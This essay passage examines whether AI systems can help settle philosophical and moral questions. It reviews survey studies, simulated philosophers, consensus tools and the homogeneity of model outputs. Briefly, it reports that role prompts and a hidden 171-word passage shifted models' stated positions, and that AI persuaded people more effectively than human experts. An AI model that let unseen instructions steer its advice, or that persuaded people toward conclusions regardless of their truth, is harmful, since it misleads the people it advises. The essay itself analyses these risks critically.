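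This plan's great advantage over the ladder is that nobody has to judge philosophical work directly. But the kind of reasoning that works on checkable questions may not work on questions that can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that science may mostly reward simple theories that fit the data, while in ethics someone who starts with the wrong intuitions may stay wrong however much they reason. A system that had learned from physics to prefer simple theories might choose utilitarianism over W. D. Ross's list of separate duties, although nothing in physics shows that morality is simple.

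The tests might also fail to distinguish systems that give opposite moral advice. Two systems could be equally good at proofs and forecasts, and so get the same scores, while one treats our horror at the surgeon who kills a visitor as evidence and the other treats it as a bias. Bentham's Bulldog proposes mixing the views of the best systems to reduce the damage from any one system's peculiarities. This helps with random errors but does not show which of the two systems is right.

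A stricter test would use questions that were eventually settled but that nobody could check for a long time. If a system favoured the existence of atoms using only the arguments and observations available in 1800, that would be some evidence that its methods can find the right answer before anyone can confirm it. It would be difficult to keep everything written since then out of the system's training, and there are few suitable questions. Most of them concern the physical world, so success would still be only indirect evidence that the methods work in ethics.

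### How AI systems answer philosophers' questions

Nobody can run Shulman's comparison yet, but researchers have asked existing systems the questions that philosophers answer. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that David Freeborn, a professor there, gave a variety of AI models the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Most of the models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised Freeborn because companies market some of them, such as Claude and Grok, as ideologically different.

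The models preferred vegetarianism or veganism to eating meat, while philosophers split almost evenly on the question. Freeborn suggests that training data and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, may explain this preference. Someone who thinks later generations will condemn eating animals as we condemn slavery could instead see it as foresight. Freeborn also found that the models' views tend to match those of particular communities, including effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He warns against simply calling these answers beliefs, because models often play a role and can change their answers under pressure.

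An informal test from January 2025, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, suggests that AI systems could agree with each other by repeating the answers most popular among philosophers. The experimenter asked five models how they would answer the survey's questions "if you had opinions on them". One model chose to switch the trolley, and said that truth is correspondence with the facts, that no moment in time is privileged as "now", and that zombies (beings physically identical to us but without consciousness) are conceivable but impossible. Each of these was the most popular listed answer in the 2009 survey, although the one about zombies had only 36 percent support. Two randomly chosen philosophers would give the same listed answer about zombies roughly 21 percent of the time. Two systems that always give the most popular answer would agree every time, but their agreement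 would add no information to the survey's.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, measured agreement more carefully. They gave eight models from six companies 42 questions about matters such as human nature, knowledge and the source of morality, with 119 possible positions, and repeated the questions ten times. For about half of the positions, either every model endorsed the position every time or no model ever did. For example, all eight described human nature as a product of both biology and environment, and society as unjust. The models disagreed most about a few topics, including whether morality has a transcendent source.

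The answers were fairly stable when the experimenters repeated the questions but much less so when they changed the instructions. Telling a model that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes shifted many of its positions, especially on moral and social questions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to play the part. A 171-word passage on mindfulness and compassion changed more than half of all positions and made the models more likely to say that truth is relative. Philosophers' verdicts also depend on irrelevant features of how a question is presented, but a paragraph that the person being advised may never see can change an AI adviser's positions on many questions.

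### AI systems as stand-ins for people

Some researchers ask models to impersonate philosophers. The answers show how a model represents other people's views, so they are poor evidence of what the model itself would conclude. But they matter for plans like the simulated reflections that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, in which a system would have to think as a particular person would.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. They had GPT-3.5, an old model, play each of the 535 people from a short description. Its average ratings differed from the humans' by 8.4 points for the physicists and 8.9 for the philosophers. The simulated people were more alike than the real ones. Their ratings usually formed a bell curve, whereas the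 real people's ratings were spread evenly or piled up at one end of the scale.

The imaginary people were also more coherent, contradicting themselves less often across the statements. This was because the model had produced more uniform people. It doesn't show better philosophy, since the model had no better evidence about electrons than the physicists did.

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, did something similar with newer models and 277 professional philosophers. They gave each model a philosopher's specialisms, training and other details, then asked it to answer the 100 PhilPapers questions as that person would, with answers scored from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The table shows the average variance of the answers to each question, which is zero if everyone answers alike.

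| Respondents | Variance | Share of the human figure (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after extra training on philosophers' answers | 0.028 | 45 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 44 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 42 |

Claude gave all 277 simulated philosophers the same answer on ten questions. The models also relied on stereotypes. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour Aristotle's account of practical reason, but the models exaggerated this gap to 69 points on average. Extra training on real philosophers' answers made the relations between answers to different questions more realistic, but it also made the simulated philosophers more alike. Predictions were worst in the philosophy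 of religion and were also weak in applied ethics, among other areas.

Part of the lost variety comes from the method, because the experimenters set each model to give its single most likely answer instead of sampling from its range of possible answers. The comparison is also uneven because the real philosophers skipped about four in five of the questions. Even so, the pattern is consistent enough to be a warning for simulated reflection. A system could predict what each of 277 people would conclude after long thought, and the predictions could match mostly because the system had represented them as the same few types of person.

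### Expert judges and moral conversations

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review, reports that general readers find it hard to identify philosophical answers written by AI, while professionals notice differences. In the best-known experiment, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, and asked experts on his work to pick his answer from a set of five. The experts succeeded about half the time, compared with the one time in five expected from guessing. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models of 2026, so newer systems could probably fool more experts. But the experiment tested imitation. To show that AI can do philosophy, a system would have to produce an argument that was new to experts and survived their objections,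 which Claude's attempts at impossibility proofs mostly failed to do.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several AI tools for helping people agree. One is the Habermas Machine, which drafts a statement meant to capture a group's shared view, collects the members' criticisms and revises the draft. When researchers at Google DeepMind tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and group members' views often moved closer together. The questions were mainly about public policy, so the trial is better evidence about finding compromises than about settling what is right.

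Other experimenters have used chatbots to move people with strong political opinions toward the middle of a scale. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object that this measure cannot show why anyone moved. A person whose view on immigration shifts from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered it, been tired, or deferred to a chatbot that seemed authoritative. They also discuss "artificial moral advisors", which help people reason from their own principles. One worry is that personalised advisors extrapolate conservatively from what a user already believes, leaving less room for the user's values to develop.

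Their own prototype, CONSIDER, instead argues against the user's position so that the user understands both sides better, following John Stuart Mill's claim that people hold even true beliefs as "dead dogma" if nobody challenges them. Success doesn't require the two sides to agree. This seems a sensible design for the most bitter disputes, in which people disagree about what counts as evidence as well as about values. But if AI can do no better on such questions, deferred reflection would leave people roughly where philosophers already are, with a better understanding of their disagreement.

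### Agreement without truth

Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several AI systems by different methods and trusting them where they converge. This is good advice only if the systems could easily have disagreed. Suppose eight models each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, agreement among all eight multiplies the odds that they are right by about 880. If they all got the answer from the same source, it multiplies the odds by only 2.3, as one model's answer would.

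Existing models are much closer to the second case. Lopez-Sola and colleagues do not treat their eight models as independent, because the models share training data and methods. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) makes the same point about models that answer open-ended questions alike, and adds that many companies probably train on the same large collections of web text. *LLMs4All* (2025) notes that biases in this text can lead models to reproduce a mainly Western canon. If models agreed that Aristotle, Kant and Mill had identified the main options in ethics, their agreement would partly reflect their training data.

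Models also agree because, after they have learned from text, developers usually use human ratings to train them toward answers people approve of. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after this stage on a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and alive. Before it, the model scored within the human range on all three. Afterwards, without having been given any argument that the world is more dangerous, it scored significantly lower on each, close to the eight commercial models.

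Approval can also remove the minority views that a long reflection most needs. In Aristotle's time, the view that slavery was unjust was a minority opinion. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared models' imitations of American voters with a national survey, and the imitations exaggerated agreement within groups and lost minority opinions.

Models disagree on some questions, though not always because they have reasoned differently. According to PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Western models portrayed political figures associated with human rights more favourably, while Chinese models favoured figures associated with state stability. In the worldview study, only DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, endorsed putting the group before the individual. If these two models reached the same moral conclusion as Western ones, that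 would be somewhat better evidence for it than agreement among eight American models, although the Chinese models have learned from much of the same text.

Letting AI systems debate each other does not reliably restore independence. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that simulated people in a discussion came to frame a question in the same ways even without being told to seek consensus. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested groups of agents that generate ideas together. Using three different models instead of one increased the diversity of ideas by 34 and 15 percent in two kinds of group where some members had more authority, but slightly reduced it in groups of equals.

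Long conversations between copies of the same model can drift even further. Anthropic reported that when copies of Claude talk freely to each other, their conversations tend to end in profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language, a pattern it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Lopez-Sola and colleagues let models converse for 60 messages and found that several reached this state. The conversations also changed the models' answers about the world in consistent directions. Someone who saw only the first and last answers might conclude that the models had reflected and come to agree.

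People who take advice from these systems could converge for equally poor reasons. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes a risk called knowledge collapse. As people get more of their information from AI systems that give similar answers, they meet fewer alternatives, and the range of views in circulation shrinks. Eventually almost everyone might accept one answer and treat the question as settled, although nobody had found a better argument for it.

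AI's skill at persuasion makes this more worrying. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such skill is useful if it works better for true conclusions than for false ones. Suppose people would accept an adviser's moral conclusion 80 percent of the time if it were right and 20 percent if it were wrong. For someone who began evenly divided, the fact that they accepted the conclusion should make them 80 percent confident that it is right. If the adviser were so persuasive that they would accept a wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time, and a right one still 80 percent, they should be only 52 percent confident.

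Experimenters could estimate this gap on questions with checkable answers by having the same system argue for the true answer to some people and a false one to others. On moral questions they could not tell which answer was false, but they could still have the system defend opposite conclusions to two similar groups. If it persuaded both groups equally well, their agreement would be evidence that it is good at persuading people, but almost no evidence that it is right.
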